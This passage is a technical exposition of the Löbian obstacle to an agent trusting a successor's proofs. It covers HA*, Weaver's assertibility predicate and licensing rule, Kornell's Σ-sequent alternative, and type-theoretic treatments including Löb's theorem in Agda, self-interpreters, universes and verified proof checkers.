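HA* proves a false sentence, ¬¬□⊥, but many of its theorems are as reliable as those of HA. *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle* identifies a large class of sentences for which A° implies A. The class contains all equations and allows "and", "or", "for all" and "exists" without restriction. It also allows "if S, then A" when S is a Σ<sub>1</sub> sentence and A belongs to the class. If HA* proves a sentence in this class, HA proves it too.

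The class includes both kinds of safety claim discussed earlier, that M′ never outputs a forbidden action and that M′ always halts with an acceptable output. HA* gives M no new permits of these kinds, and no false ones if HA is sound. The class also includes the more complicated claim that a valve eventually stops moving. It excludes ¬¬□⊥ because the "if" part, ¬□⊥, is not a Σ<sub>1</sub> sentence.

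For sentences outside the class, the designers can still rely on the translation. If HA* proves A and HA is sound, A° is true even when A is not. Mojtahedi's axioms include a version of this idea, called the "complete reflection principle". This idea does not help M approve a successor, because inferring that A° is true from a proof in HA again requires reflection for HA.

Let A be the statement "the ship survives every load". Suppose M′ searches through all proofs in HA* and launches the ship once it finds a proof of A. M can prove in HA* that if A is true, M′ will launch. To approve M′, M must prove that if M′ launches, A is true. This is □A → A, which HA* proves only if it proves A.

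Even the implication that M can prove is weaker than it looks, because A translates to "the ship survives every load, and HA proves that it does". If the ship survives every load but HA cannot prove it, M′ will never launch. Dropping excluded middle lets a theory contain "if A, then A is provable" without proving □⊥, but it still gives M no general reason to believe what M′ will prove.

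## Weaver's assertibility systems

Nik Weaver's assertibility systems grew out of his work on truth and circularity in the foundations of mathematics, which he began publishing in 2009. He told MIRI that he applied them to the agents' trust problem after reading Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper on the Löbian obstacle. The systems depend on intuitionistic logic. They have a law that leads from A to As(A), meaning "A is rationally justified", whereas the similar law in HA* leads from A to "A is formally provable". M can keep classical arithmetic and give up excluded middle only for sentences that contain As.

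### Justification instead of derivation

As(A) means that there is a rationally compelling justification for A. In mathematics the justification is a proof, but it need not be a derivation in any particular theory. For example, someone who accepts PA as sound can justify the claim that PA is consistent, although PA cannot prove it. In *The semantic conception of proof*, Weaver (2011) describes such a proof as a text that compels rational acceptance of its conclusion. One must also be able, in principle, to recognize it as a proof.

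Weaver distinguishes more sharply between "A" and "A is provable" than most constructivists do. On the usual account, a proof of a "for all" statement is a method that yields a proof of each instance. A trivial program can take positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, and print a calculation showing that a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> differs from c<sup>n</sup>. Fermat's last theorem is true, so the program always succeeds and, on the usual account, would count as a proof of the theorem. Weaver would not accept the program even with a proof that it works, because that would show only that every instance is provable. He requires a single argument that compels acceptance of every instance.

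In the 2013 paper, Weaver gives six laws for As:

| Law | Idea behind it |
|---|---|
| As(A ∧ B) ↔ As(A) ∧ As(B) | Two proofs side by side prove both sentences |
| As(A ∨ B) ↔ As(A) ∨ As(B) | A proof of "A or B" is a proof of A or a proof of B |
| As(A → B) → (As(A) → As(B)) | Proofs of A → B and A combine into a proof of B |
| As(∀n A(n)) ↔ ∀n As(A(n)) | Proofs of all the instances combine into one proof |
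| ∃n As(A(n)) → As(∃n A(n)) | A proof of one instance proves that there is one |
| A → As(A) | One can recognize a proof of A as a proof |

The last law is *capture*. It is the completeness principle with As in place of □.

The law for "for all" fails for formal provability, as Weaver's counterexample to reflectively coherent trust showed. He can defend the law for As only by allowing infinitely long proofs, so that separate proofs of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on together form one proof of ∀n A(n). The predicate As therefore covers justifications that no agent could write down. If M's arithmetic is classical, M can even prove for each arithmetical sentence A that A or its negation is assertible, because A ∨ ¬A holds and capture applies to both sides.

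### Capture without release

The converse of capture, As(A) → A, is *release*. It would let M infer A from a justification of A, which M could not do at the outset. Weaver leaves release out, although it sounds obvious, because he thinks it is circular. If we adopt it as a law, we can use it in the same proofs whose soundness it implies.

Weaver compares release to an axiom that asserts the consistency of the theory containing it. Such an axiom produces a contradiction, whereas an axiom that covers only proofs people already trusted does not.

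Weaver (2025), in *Truth and meaningfulness*, grants that a rationally compelling proof of 0 = 1 would be outrageous but denies that it is impossible. Mathematicians keep accepting new axioms, and nothing outside mathematics guarantees that the growing collection will stay consistent. Weaver therefore rejects the argument that at least As(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 must hold because such a proof is absurd.

### "This sentence is not assertible"

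The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L with L ↔ ¬As(L). Weaver analysed a similar sentence in *Constructive truth and circularity* (2009), and *Reasoning about constructive concepts* (2011) applies the approach to Russell's paradox about concepts that do not apply to themselves. Write ⊥ for 0 = 1. With capture but not release, M can reason as follows:

1. Suppose L. Then ¬As(L), by the definition of L. But capture gives As(L), a contradiction. So ¬L.
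2. By capture, As(¬L).
3. Suppose As(L). Together with line 2, this gives As(L ∧ ¬L), and so As(⊥). So As(L) → As(⊥).
4. Since L is equivalent to ¬As(L), line 1 gives ¬¬As(L). With line 3, this gives ¬¬As(⊥).

M has refuted both L and "L is not assertible". This comes close to a contradiction, but M cannot infer As(L) from ¬¬As(L).

If we add release, the system becomes inconsistent. As(L) → L and ¬L together give ¬As(L), which is equivalent to L, so M has proved both L and ¬L. Capture is not to blame. Weaver (2025), in *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, derives a contradiction from release and the weaker rule that whatever one has proved is assertible:

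1. Release gives As(L) → L, and L implies ¬As(L). So As(L) → ¬As(L), and therefore ¬As(L).
2. This is equivalent to L, so we have proved L.
3. Whatever one has proved is assertible, so As(L), which contradicts line 1.

This derivation doesn't use excluded middle either, so intuitionistic logic does not make release safe.

Adding excluded middle for As(L), by contrast, lets M prove As(⊥), "a falsehood is assertible". If As(L) holds, line 3 of the first argument gives As(⊥). If ¬As(L) holds, then so does L, which contradicts line 1, and anything follows, including As(⊥). As(⊥) is not itself a contradiction, but it implies As(B) for every sentence B, because ⊥ → B is a logical law and capture makes it assertible. An agent that accepts As(B) as a permit would then have a permit for every action, so M needs intuitionistic logic to avoid this.

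The strong Löb law, (As(A) → A) → A, also follows from the laws for As by the usual argument. Assuming release for a particular sentence A is therefore equivalent to assuming A, just as with □ in HA*. Löb's reasoning still applies to Weaver's notion of proof, but he gives M a way to act on As(A) without deriving A.

### A system that vouches for its own theorems

Weaver starts with a theory S that extends PA and whose axioms a program can recognize. He then builds a larger system, here written S<sub>As</sub>, that contains:

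- the axioms of S, including excluded middle for arithmetical sentences
- intuitionistic logic and induction for all sentences, including those that contain As
- the six laws for As
- one further axiom, "every axiom listed above is assertible", which he calls the jump axiom

Capture already shows that each listed axiom is assertible, but only one at a time. The jump axiom states in a single sentence that all of them are assertible. Because this is one sentence, capture applies to it directly, and it needs no further jump axiom. Weaver thereby avoids the regress in which each new axiom of trust creates a theory that needs another.

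Let □ now mean provability in S<sub>As</sub>. Weaver proves that S<sub>As</sub> has this theorem:

*Every theorem of S<sub>As</sub> is assertible.*

The proof is by induction on the number of lines in a derivation. The axioms are assertible, by the jump axiom and capture. Modus ponens is the system's only rule, because Weaver writes the rules for "for all" and "exists" as axioms. If A and A → B are assertible, then B is too, by the third law. So every line of every derivation is assertible. M can prove this for all theorems at once, so it proves □A → As(A) for every A.

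The system also proves that its own consistency is assertible. Let N(g) be "g does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S<sub>As</sub>". By the argument in Weaver's counterexample, M proves that every instance is provable, ∀g □N(g). The theorem above then gives ∀g As(N(g)), and the law for "for all" gives As(∀g N(g)). This does not conflict with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because without release M cannot infer ∀g N(g) from As(∀g N(g)).

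Neither argument needs excluded middle for arithmetic, so Weaver could have started from HA instead of PA. But giving up classical arithmetic here would not benefit M.

### Why false permits do not appear

Weaver shows that if S is sound and A is a false arithmetical sentence, then S<sub>As</sub> does not prove A, As(A), As(As(A)) or any further iteration. This matters because proving As(A) would be of little use if M could also prove it for false sentences.

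He proves this by building an infinite series of lists of rejected sentences, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each list contains everything on the lists before it:

- A false equation goes on list 0.
- As(B) goes on a list if B is on the previous one. List 0 contains no sentence of the form As(B).
- "And", "or", "for all" and "exists" work as they do for falsehood. For example, "A and B" is on a list if A or B is.
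- A → B goes on a list if that list or an earlier one contains B but not A.

So ⊥ is on list 0, As(⊥) first appears on list 1, and As(As(⊥)) first appears on list 2. Every false arithmetical sentence is on list 0, so putting one or more copies of As in front of it gives a sentence on a later list.

Capture is never on a list, because that would require a list containing As(A) but not A, and As(A) appears only after A does. Release for ⊥ is on list 0, which contains ⊥ but not As(⊥). Weaver checks that no axiom of S<sub>As</sub> is ever on a list, and that if A and A → B are both absent from every list, B is too. So no theorem is on a list. Since release for ⊥ and ⊥ itself are both on list 0, neither is a theorem, which proves the result and shows that the system is consistent.

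The lists also show how ¬¬As(⊥) can be a theorem when As(⊥) is not. Since ¬As(⊥) is the instance of release for ⊥, it is on every list from the start. Its negation, ¬¬As(⊥), could go on a list only if some list contained ⊥ but not ¬As(⊥), and none does. As(⊥) and ¬As(⊥) are both rejected, so M can prove neither.

### The new licensing rule and the four demands

Weaver's licensing rule is that if A permits an action, As(A) permits it too. The earlier, wider rule did the same for □A. Since M proves □A → As(A), the new rule covers everything the earlier one did and also meets the demands that the earlier one could not:

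| Demand | What M has proved | What M can derive |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic trust | □A, from a helper's report | As(A) |
| Reflective trust | □A, by its own short argument | As(A) |
| Reflectively coherent trust | ∀n □A(n) | ∀n As(A(n)), then As(∀n A(n)) |
| Disjunctive trust | A ∨ □A | A ∨ As(A), then As(A) |

In the last row, capture turns A into As(A), so both alternatives lead to As(A).

Disjunctive trust works better here than in HA. S<sub>As</sub> uses classical logic for arithmetic, so M can reason by cases on the Riemann hypothesis, as in Weaver's spaceship example. M can also prove G ∨ □G for its Gödel sentence G, derive As(G) and act on it. Neither the classical agent in PA nor the constructive agent in HA could act when its own Gödel sentence was the permit.

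The rule avoids permitting too much in the case where deleting every box did. Weaver points out that M cannot use PA's theorem "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1" to do whatever "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1" would permit. M can go from □ to As but not back, and the laws do not let M infer As(A → B) from As(A) → As(B).

Applying the rule twice makes As(As(A)) a permit too. This is safe for arithmetical permits because the lists cover chains of any length. But the designers must not add it to the theory as the law As(As(A)) → As(A). When A is ⊥, this law and the strong Löb law for As(⊥) would together prove As(⊥), and M would again have a permit for everything. The licensing rule is harmless because M never uses it as a premise.

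Designers who trust PA have a simpler alternative. M could keep reasoning in PA and act on anything that follows from PA's theorems together with uniform reflection for PA, "for every x, if PA proves A(x), then A(x)". This meets all four demands for proofs in PA. But if a helper used the reflection axioms in its own proof, M could not act on a report that the proof exists unless the designers added further axioms. In S<sub>As</sub>, M can act on reports of proofs that themselves use the laws for As.

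### If every sentence were assertible

Weaver notes that any model of S becomes a model of S<sub>As</sub> if we count every sentence as assertible. All six laws and the jump axiom then hold trivially. The theorem that every theorem is assertible also holds, but every false sentence is assertible too. The axioms therefore do not require As to mean rational justification.

If each sentence has to be either true or false, this trivial reading is the only one possible. M proves ¬¬As(⊥), which would then make As(⊥) true, and As(⊥) makes everything assertible. *The Friedman-Sheard programme in intuitionistic logic* (Leigh and Rathjen, 2012) likewise finds that a group of truth principles that includes capture has essentially only the "everything is true" model. The lists offer a more informative reading, but it is not two-valued.

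The self-verification theorems also give the designers little reason to trust S, because they hold for any S that extends PA, even an inconsistent one. Weaver gives the example of PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". This theory is consistent, but the axiom implies that S<sub>As</sub> proves 0 = 1, and since every theorem is assertible, M can derive As(0 = 1). An agent built on this theory would prove that its consistency is assertible and would also have a permit for every action. The designers therefore need S to be sound, not just consistent.

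They also can't leave the question to M. To confirm that the licensing rule is safe, M would have to prove that As(A) implies A for the sentences it might act on. This is release, so the obstacle has moved from M's theory to its licensing rule. Designers can show that the rule is safe for arithmetical permits, but their argument assumes that S is sound. In the MIRI interview, Weaver accepts that M still cannot infer A, and describes the earlier rule for □A as "finessing" the difficulty by stipulating that a proof that a proof exists is good enough.

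Weaver regards arithmetic as only a convenient example and expects a similar safety result for the set theory ZFC (ZF with the axiom of choice), assuming that inaccessible cardinals exist. These are infinite sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. A richer theory would let M reason about more kinds of permit, but M's designers would have to trust more assumptions.

### The possibility M cannot rule out

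M's theory also refutes "0 = 1 is not assertible". Since As(⊥) implies As(A) for every sentence A, M can prove ¬¬As(A) for every A, as Leigh and Rathjen show for their own system. For example, M can refute both "it is not assertible that the ship will explode" and "it is not assertible that the ship is safe". M can therefore never prove that a particular sentence has no justification, so a designer could not rely on M proving ¬As(A) to show that a dangerous action would never receive a permit.

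Weaver has defended this result, ¬¬As(⊥), since 2011. Classically, it would mean that a falsehood has a compelling proof. Constructively, he argues, it means only that assuming ⊥ to be unprovable leads to a contradiction, and nobody is entitled to that assumption because making it would mean vouching for all proofs at once. In the October 2025 paper, Weaver paraphrases the result as "we cannot rule out the possibility that ⊥ is assertible". He calls the corresponding result about the sentence L "not a happy conclusion" but says it contains no contradiction.

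He also compares the result to PA, which proves that if it proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent. The comparison isn't exact, because adding the consistency of PA to PA as an axiom gives a consistent theory, whereas adding ¬As(⊥) to S<sub>As</sub> produces a contradiction. By Gödel's theorem, M can't prove that its theory is consistent, but it can still assume so and reason from there. In S<sub>As</sub>, M can't even assume that justified claims are never false.

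S<sub>As</sub> still has one advantage over HA*, which refutes its own consistency statement. If S is sound, S<sub>As</sub> proves no false arithmetical sentence, so it cannot refute its own consistency. The troublesome theorem is about As, not actual derivations.

### Release as a rule

Several of Weaver's systems contain release as a rule of inference, which lets us conclude A once we have *proved* As(A). This rule is weaker than the law As(A) → A because it does not apply when we have only assumed As(A). It is comparable to Markov's rule: HA is closed under that rule but does not prove Markov's principle.

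Leigh and Rathjen found independently that intuitionistic logic makes this possible. They took twelve principles about truth that Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard had classified in classical logic, added three more, and determined which combinations are consistent in an intuitionistic theory. Most of the classically inconsistent combinations remained inconsistent, but capture together with the release rule became consistent. The classical proof of inconsistency infers As(L) from ¬¬As(L), which intuitionistic logic does not allow, and then uses the release rule to derive L, which we have already refuted.

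Their consistency proof resembles Weaver's lists. They start with a model in which every sentence counts as true, and in each later model the new truth predicate applies only to sentences that hold in the previous one. The resulting theory contains some laws that Weaver omitted because he saw no justification for them, such as the converse of his law for "exists". So consistency alone is not enough to determine which laws As should have.

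With the release rule, M could derive any sentence whose assertibility it has proved, so it would not need the new licensing rule for that sentence. Weaver's lists show that the release rule is safe to add to S<sub>As</sub> when S is sound. If A is on a list, As(A) is on the next one, so if As(A) is not on any list, neither is A. With the release rule, M could infer that S<sub>As</sub> is consistent from its proof that this consistency is assertible. By Gödel's theorem, though, S<sub>As</sub> with the release rule still cannot prove its own consistency.

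Weaver left the rule out in 2013 because it complicates self-verification. If a proof of A uses the rule k times, M can conclude only that A preceded by k + 1 copies of As is true, and a report that A is provable need not state k. He also thinks his objection to release as a law applies to the rule. Someone who adopts the rule for all proofs assumes that every compelling proof of As(A), including those that use the rule, provides a proof of A. He therefore accepts it only in particular settings and suggests building up to it by accepting proofs that use it once, then twice, and so on.

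### Adding truth and meaningfulness

M originally could not state trust in its theory as a single sentence about truth, because a truth predicate for its own language led to the liar paradox. Weaver's two 2025 papers add such a predicate, along with a predicate for meaningfulness. The classical scheme "A if and only if 'A' is true" holds only for meaningful sentences.

Let K be the sentence "K is not true". If K is meaningful, the scheme applies to it and makes a contradiction assertible. If K is not meaningful, then it is assertible that K is not true, because Weaver stipulates that meaningless sentences are not true. But that is K itself, and everything assertible is meaningful, so K cannot be meaningless. Weaver leaves open whether K is meaningful, but excluded middle would force an answer.

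The October paper presents a small formal system called ATM, for assertibility, truth and meaningfulness. For a sentence that might not be meaningful, ATM has only the axiom that if the sentence is meaningful, its truth scheme is assertible. ATM counts a sentence as meaningful if its references to truth are not circular. A sentence such as "K is assertible" is meaningful whatever the status of K. Capture has the same conditional form, and release appears only as a rule. According to Weaver, the release rule is a convenience that he could replace with a few more specific rules.

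He proves ATM consistent by again building a collection of rejected sentences, starting with ⊥. At the next level he rejects every claim that a circular sentence is meaningful or assertible. After that, he adds "A is assertible" one level after he adds A. The collection contains no axioms, and the rules never lead from sentences outside it to one inside it, so ⊥ is not a theorem.

So whenever ATM proves A, it also proves that A is meaningful, assertible and true, but it does this separately for each theorem. ATM has no arithmetic and no "for all", so unlike S<sub>As</sub>, it cannot state that all its theorems are assertible, and M could not use it to reason about a helper's derivations. The July paper describes a richer version with quantifiers, for which Weaver gives a consistency proof in his 2025 book *Constructive Countablism*.

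The truth predicate does not restore release either. Adding the principle "whatever is assertible is true" would make ATM inconsistent. Since 0 = 1 is meaningful, "0 = 1 is true" is equivalent to 0 = 1, so the principle would imply As(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, which ATM refutes.

### Kornell's alternative

Other logicians seem to have published little about Weaver's systems. Kornell (2017), in *On sequents of Σ formulas*, adapts the assertibility predicate but, unlike Weaver, thinks even intuitionistic logic is too strong for reasoning about the whole mathematical universe, because it is enough to derive the liar paradox. Kornell accepts a sentence as meaningful only if some procedure would halt exactly when the sentence is true. In arithmetic these are essentially the Σ<sub>1</sub> sentences. This language has no general "not" or "if", so the paradox cannot arise, and the language can contain its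 own truth predicate.

Kornell calls a sentence assertible relative to a fixed theory if it follows from that theory and the true sentences of the restricted kind, in a version of intuitionistic logic with infinitely long formulas. He proves that a sentence of the restricted kind is true if and only if it is assertible, so both capture and release hold for it. To turn the infinitely long derivations into proofs of his own restricted kind, he adds an axiom of repeated reflection, so some of the trust comes from an assumption.

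Weaver's theories consist of inferences from one restricted sentence or formula to another, and some of them prove that each of their own inferences preserves truth. For any particular proof, such a theory can show that the first line is true, then each later line in turn, so the proof doesn't end in a falsehood. It cannot combine these arguments into a proof of its own consistency, because it lacks the induction rule that would cover proofs of every length. M could use such a theory to check any particular proof it has, but not to show in advance that all the proofs a successor might find are sound.

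## Type theory: interpreters, universes and proof checkers

In type theory a proof is a program, and an agent that trusts every proof in its theory needs an interpreter for its own programming language. The Löbian obstacle then becomes a fact about programming languages, and proof assistants based on type theories, such as Agda, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean, can check the arguments about it.

### Propositions as types

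A type is a kind of data, such as "number" or "list of numbers". Type theory also treats every proposition as a type whose elements are its proofs, so proving a proposition means writing a program of that type. This is the Curry–Howard correspondence, and it follows the intuitionistic explanation of the logical words:

| Proposition | Element of the corresponding type |
|---|---|
| A ∧ B | a pair of an element of A and an element of B |
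| A ∨ B | an element of A or an element of B, with a label for the side |
| A → B | a function from A to B |
| ∀n A(n) | a function that takes each n to an element of A(n) |
| ∃n A(n) | a pair of a number n and an element of A(n) |
| ⊥ | none |

Kleene's realizers are programs too, but showing that a realizer works takes a separate proof. In type theory, a type checker decides from the source code whether a program has the right type, and a program that fails this check is not a proof even if it works.

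These programs also have to halt. Suppose a language accepted the definition "to compute f(x), compute f(x)". Since f never returns anything, it could have any type, including the type of functions from numbers to ⊥, and f(0) would then be a proof of ⊥. Type checkers therefore accept a recursive definition only if it passes a strict termination test.

The core languages contain no program for excluded middle. Users can add it as an axiom, but a computation that reaches the axiom gets stuck because there is no rule for evaluating it.

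### Source code as a type

*Löb's Theorem: A Functional Pearl of Dependently Typed Quining* (Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein, 2016) represents provability by a type of source code. It defines □X as the type of syntax trees (source code stored as structured data) for programs of type X. An element of □X plays the same role as the number p in Prf(p, X), so □X has an element exactly when X is provable.

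A program of type □X → X is an interpreter. It takes the source code of any program of type X and returns the value that program would compute. The decoding method that made reflection look constructively obvious was an informal description of an interpreter, and the program Extract, which realizes reflection for HA, works much like one. M needs an interpreter that passes the type checker of the language it interprets.

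### A twelve-line proof

Gross and colleagues define a very small language inside Agda. Its types are built from function types and □, and its only constructor for programs is Löb. If f is source code of type □X → X, then Löb f is source code of type X.

This simply assumes Löb's theorem, so the work lies in showing that the assumption is harmless. Each type X of the small language gets an Agda type ⟦X⟧, and each piece of source code of type X gets an element of ⟦X⟧. The important clause is

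⟦Löb f⟧ = ⟦f⟧(Löb f)

Here ⟦f⟧ is an Agda function that takes source code of type X, so we can apply it to Löb f, which is such source code. Agda accepts the definition as terminating because the definition interprets only f, which is a smaller part of Löb f, and passes Löb f itself along as data without running it.

After adding ⊥ and a type ⊤ with a single element, Gross and colleagues prove three theorems in a line or two each:

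- *Soundness*: no source code has type ⊥. If e did, ⟦e⟧ would be an element of Agda's empty type.
- *Incompleteness*: the language has no program of type ¬□⊥. Such a program would have type □⊥ → ⊥, and Löb would turn it into a program of type ⊥.
- *No general self-interpreter*: the language does not have a program of type □X → X for every X, because it has none for ⊥.

Agda therefore proves ¬□⊥, but nobody can translate that proof into the small language. The third theorem still allows interpreters for some types in a richer language. For example, a correct interpreter for ⊤ can ignore the source code and return the type's only element. As in arithmetic, □X → X is available only when X already has a proof.

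This development is easy to overinterpret, because its three theorems are unsurprising for a language with so few programs. In the first version the small language has none, because Löb can only build a program from an existing one and nothing provides the first. Adding ⊤ gives the language exactly one program.

The more useful result is that Löb's theorem can be consistently added to larger languages, such as those with functions, pairs or numbers, if the interpretation of each new constructor is "local", meaning that it does not depend on the form of its arguments. The clause for Löb is local in the same way. It does not depend on how f is built, so it still works after the language is extended. This does not show that every total language satisfies the theorem, or derive the theorem from anything simpler.

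The same clause shows what goes wrong if we add an interpreter. Let *interp* be a new constructor of type □X → X, with the obvious meaning ⟦interp⟧(e) = ⟦e⟧. Then

⟦Löb interp⟧ = ⟦interp⟧(Löb interp) = ⟦Löb interp⟧

and the computation goes round in a circle, so Agda rejects the definition.

### A type that refers to its own source code

Gross and colleagues also derive Löb's theorem in about a hundred lines, using a type-level version of a quine, a program that prints its own source code. A quine is usually written as a template with a hole, which the program fills with a quoted copy of the template. The proof of the diagonal lemma uses the same trick when it substitutes the number e into the formula with code e.

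They assume that for any suitable φ there is a type Q that one can convert to φ(source code of Q) and back. Taking φ(v) to be □v → X gives a type H that is interchangeable with □H → X. Now let f be a program of type □X → X:

1. Let h be source code of type H. Converting it gives source code of type □H → X.
2. Quoting h, which means writing source code that produces h, gives source code of type □H.
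3. Applying the result of step 1 to the result of step 2 gives source code of type X. This is a method for getting from □H to □X.
4. Following that method with f gives a program of type □H → X, which converts to a program k of type H.
5. Converting k back and applying it to its own source code gives a program of type X.

This is the earlier thirteen-line proof written as a program. Contraction, the rule that lets one use an assumption twice, appears as the use of the variable h in both steps 1 and 2. Without the quoting, the program would be the standard trick for making an untyped program call itself, and it could run forever. Gross and colleagues similarly explain Curry's paradox by saying that evaluating the sentence never ends if it runs its own quoted text instead of mentioning the text's source code.

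According to the repository *lob*, Jason Gross began this formalization with Benja Fallenstein's help at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop in June 2015. The proof still assumes the quine. The 2016 paper outlines a version that constructs it, but the template is source code with a hole for source code with a hole, and so on, so its type would be infinitely long. The outlined version avoids this by packing the type of the hole together with the hole's contents and checking the type on unpacking. Even this version assumes a function that quotes source code, and the paper leaves a version for the whole of Martin-Löf's type theory to future work.

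Löb's theorem also applies to agents that read each other's source code. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting. An agent called FairBot cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. When FairBot plays against itself, "if it is provable that FairBot cooperates, then FairBot cooperates" is true by design, so by Löb's theorem FairBot cooperates. FairBot can prove this instance of reflection because its own action makes the sentence true. M cannot use this method for "the ship will not blow up", because finding a proof does not make the ship safe.

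### The self-interpreter for F-omega

Programmers long believed that a total language cannot contain its own interpreter. Suppose u(x, y) runs the program with code x on input y and always halts. Then p(x) = u(x, x) + 1 also always halts. If c is the code of p, then p(c) = u(c, c) + 1 = p(c) + 1, which is impossible.

Yet *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* (Brown and Palsberg, 2016) presents a self-interpreter for F-omega, a typed language in which every program halts. *The Normalization Barrier Revisited* (Ding and Zhang, 2024) explains how this interpreter avoids the argument above. Each program is represented by data whose type depends on the program's type, and a function called *unquote* recovers the program from that data. The type checker need not accept u(x, x), in which the same x is both the code of a function and that function's input. The type checker and the procedure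 that turns programs into data are both outside F-omega.

Gross and colleagues talked to Matt Brown about the apparent conflict. The F-omega representation has no separate source code for types, which their proof needs to form H. Without it, one version of the Löb constructor breaks Agda's rules for defining data. The other has type □(X → X) → □X, which would turn the identity function on ⊥ into a proof of ⊥. F-omega is therefore not a counterexample, because the claim that self-interpreters are impossible covers only total languages that satisfy Löb's theorem.

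The F-omega interpreter would not help M much. Before M could use *unquote* on a file from its helper, a type checker outside the language would have to confirm that the file represents a program of type X. At that point M would already have a checked proof of X.

Brown and Palsberg's definition of a self-interpreter is also very permissive. Andrej Bauer's *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T* (Mathematics and Computation, 2016) shows that practically any total language with numbers and pairs meets its conditions. Bauer gives an example for System T, a simple total language, and says he "abused" the definition. One commenter objects that nothing in the language guarantees that a supposed representation came from quoting a program.

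Ding and Zhang recover the old limit by changing the definition of an interpreter. Their interpreter takes any program as a number, even one with type errors, checks its types, and returns either the code of the program's final value or an error. This is closer to how ordinary interpreters work and to M's situation, where a helper's report arrives as a string of symbols. If F-omega contained both such an interpreter and a function for joining two pieces of code, one could again write the diagonal program, so F-omega cannot contain both.

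A self-reducer, which turns the representation of a program into the representation of its final value, is harder to build. Greg Brown reports in *A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose* that nobody has found one for a language in which every computation ends. His version for System T takes an extra input, the "fuel", that limits the computation.

### Guarded recursion

Some useful programs should never finish, such as a controller that issues a command every hour. Guarded recursion allows them in a total language by tracking when data becomes available. The type ▷A, pronounced "later A", contains values of type A that will be available one step from now. An endless list of numbers is then a number together with ▷(an endless list of numbers).

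The rule for recursion is (▷A → A) → A, the strong Löb law with ▷ in place of □. To construct an element of A, one may assume that an element will be available one step later. For example, the list 0, 0, 0, … can be defined as "0, followed by this same list, later". The type checker rejects "the list whose first number is its own first number", because that definition needs the value now. Löb's axiom inspired a series of such type theories, beginning with the work of Hiroshi Nakano (Das, van der Giessen and Marin, 2024, *Intuitionistic Gödel-Löb Logic, à la Simpson*).

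One can picture a type as having a version for each stage 0, 1, 2 and so on, where stage n allows n further steps of computation. At stage n + 1, ▷A means that A holds at stage n. At stage 0 there is no later step, so ▷A holds trivially. If ▷A implies A at every stage, then A holds at stage 0, therefore at stage 1, and so on, by ordinary induction on the number of steps.

In the same picture, ▷A → A fails in general, because ▷⊥ holds at stage 0 and ⊥ does not. Adding ▷A → A for every A would also let the recursion rule prove every A, including ⊥. Conversely, A → ▷A always holds, since a value available now is also available later. nLab notes that this already makes ▷ quite different from provability.

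M can use the rule to verify a controller that runs forever. Let Safe mean "the current command is allowed, and later Safe". M assumes ▷Safe, checks that the current command is allowed in any state the controller can reach, and concludes Safe. This works if M can analyse the controller's commands directly. If the controller is a successor that issues a command whenever it has proved the command safe, M has to show that what the successor proves about the current command is true. This requires □A → A, and ▷ does not help because ▷A is about time, not source code.

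### Universes

A universe is a type whose elements are themselves types. In Lean, Type 0 contains ordinary types such as the natural numbers, Type 1 contains Type 0, Type 2 contains Type 1, and so on. Per Martin-Löf's first type theory, from 1971, had a simpler design with one universe that contained every type, including itself. Jean-Yves Girard soon derived a contradiction from it, which amounts to a program of type ⊥ that never halts. The theory did not include excluded middle, so omitting that law does not make this kind of self-reference safe.

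Universes let a type theory prove that a smaller one is sound. To interpret a language, we need a function ⟦·⟧ that maps each of its types to an actual type, and some universe must contain all the results. If the language has n universes of its own, one more universe above them is enough. The larger theory can then prove □X → ⟦X⟧, where □X means that X is provable in the smaller theory. Taking X to be ⊥ shows that the smaller theory is consistent. Gross and colleagues interpret their small languages in Agda in the same way.

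An agent M whose type theory has five universes can approve a successor M′ with four, without seeing M′'s proofs in advance. M cannot do the same for a successor with five, since M would have to prove its own theory consistent. Each successor approved this way therefore has at least one universe fewer than the agent that approved it.

Agda, Rocq and Lean have infinitely many universes, but any single proof uses only finitely many. For any particular n, an agent M that reasons in such a theory can, in principle, prove that the part with the first n universes is sound. It cannot prove this for all n at once, because that would imply the consistency of the whole theory. M has the same problem in PA, where it can prove reflection for each finite set of PA's axioms but not for PA as a whole.

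### Verified proof checkers

So far we have assumed that the proof checker works correctly. In *MetaRocq*, Tabareau, Winterhalter and colleagues (2025) put Rocq's checker at 18,000 lines of code, with about one critical bug every year. The MetaRocq project describes Rocq's type theory inside Rocq and uses Rocq to verify a new checker for it.

The theory's rules take about 1,000 lines, the theorems about those rules take 150,000, and the checker takes 20,000. The theorems include subject reduction, the theorem that a program keeps its type as it runs. The checker is sound and complete, which means that it accepts a program exactly when the rules give the program the stated type. For example, when it compares two expressions, it returns either a proof that they are equal under the rules or a proof that they are not.

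These proofs rest on two assumptions. The first is normalization, which means that every computation that starts from a well-typed program ends. The checker needs this because types can contain programs, and comparing two types may require running those programs. MetaRocq states normalization as an axiom because normalization implies that Rocq is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem Rocq cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. The implication holds because a program of type ⊥ would have to end in a value of type ⊥, and there are no such values. *Coq Coq Correct!*, which presents the first version of the verified checker, describes this verification as moving from a "trusted code base" to a "trusted theory base".

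The second assumption is that the test that decides which recursive definitions are acceptable has certain properties. MetaRocq treats this test as a black box. The test keeps changing. In *Towards Formalising the Guard Checker of Rocq*, Tan and Forster (2025) list restrictions in 2014 and 2022 and a relaxation in 2024, and they are working on a formal description of the test. Gödel's theorem does not obviously prevent anyone from removing this assumption, since the test is an ordinary program.

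Rocq (2026) lists a MetaRocq release from June 2026 that contains the certified checker and the main theorems about the type theory. The project also includes work on quotation, with the goal of proving □X → □□X and Löb's theorem for Rocq itself. According to a copy of the project's documentation on Gitpedia, the version for typed programs is unfinished.

Normalization can be proved rather than assumed as an axiom when the theory being checked is weak enough. *McTT* (2025) describes a verified checker, written in Rocq, for a core version of Martin-Löf's type theory, and proves that theory's normalization and consistency.

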